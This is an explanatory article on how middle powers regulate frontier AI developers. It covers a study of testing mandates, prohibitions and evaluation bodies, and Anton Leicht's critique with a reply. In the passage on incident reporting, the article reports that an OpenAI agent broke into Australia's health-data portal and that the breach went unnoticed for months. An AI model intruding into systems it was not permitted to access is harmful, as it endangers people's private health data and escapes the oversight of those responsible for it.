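Even where AI laws exist, they seldom apply to the companies that build the models. The paper counts only two binding rules that require developers to test their models, one in the EU and one in South Korea, though its abstract mentions only the EU's. The two laws cover different models. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 training operations, and a model must also meet two further conditions, so one trained with 5 × 10^25 would face special duties in the EU but not in South Korea.

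Ninety prohibitions forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. Only one of the prohibitions covers help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, wants governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, but negotiators would have very little national law to copy on the most dangerous capabilities.

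Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models that companies choose to submit, but it cannot order companies to change them.

The study's categories come partly from the EU AI Act, which favours the EU, and its sample is not representative of middle powers in general. It also measures law on paper, which can understate a government's influence. Japan has no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence.

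### Leicht's objection and a reply

Anton Leicht, a co-author of *The AI Divide*, thinks that most attempts by middle powers to influence frontier development are a mistake. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), he told AI safety campaigners that they had no realistic account of how a law in Brussels or a declaration in New York would change what American companies build. If a European rule became a real burden, he argues, a developer would ask the US government for help and the EU would probably back down. He expects even less from the UN, which has no power over AI development if a major power objects.

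Leicht also thinks the best moment for middle powers to set global AI rules has passed. The EU's data-protection law spread abroad partly because officials worked it out before most politicians were paying attention. AI is now at the centre of politics, and the US government watches for foreign rules that affect American companies. Leicht adds that trying to set global rules backfires. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and governments would be using their limited influence on the world's behalf before their own citizens'. He would rather middle powers defended themselves against AI-enabled crime and prepared for economic disruption. He has since told the interviewer Tom Reed that allied democracies should go further and build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

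His criticism of the UN is persuasive, because the panel and the dialogue cannot stop a government that ignores them. His criticism of domestic law is weaker because, as Schwab and colleagues point out, most middle-power rules already do what he recommends by governing how banks, public bodies and online platforms use AI. Governments can also strengthen those rules without a treaty, for example by requiring a company to fix the problems a national testing body finds before the public sector may buy its model.

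Some rules on developers also serve the national interest in the way Leicht wants. Australia's government, for example, did not learn for about three months that an OpenAI agent had broken into its health-data portal. Schwab and colleagues studied Australia and other jurisdictions outside the EU and found none that legally required AI developers to report serious incidents. A law requiring a report within three days would have protected Australians, and Canberra could defend it as ordinary security policy. It would also benefit people in other countries by making developers watch their agents more closely.

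The reply still depends on governments being willing to punish a company that breaks the law. In January Leicht predicted that the EU would back down once enforcement became costly to an American developer. If the Commission opens its case against OpenAI and Anthropic, orders changes and keeps them in place when Trump objects, Leicht will have been wrong about the largest market among the middle powers. If the Commission settles for vague assurances, smaller countries will have little reason to think they could do better.
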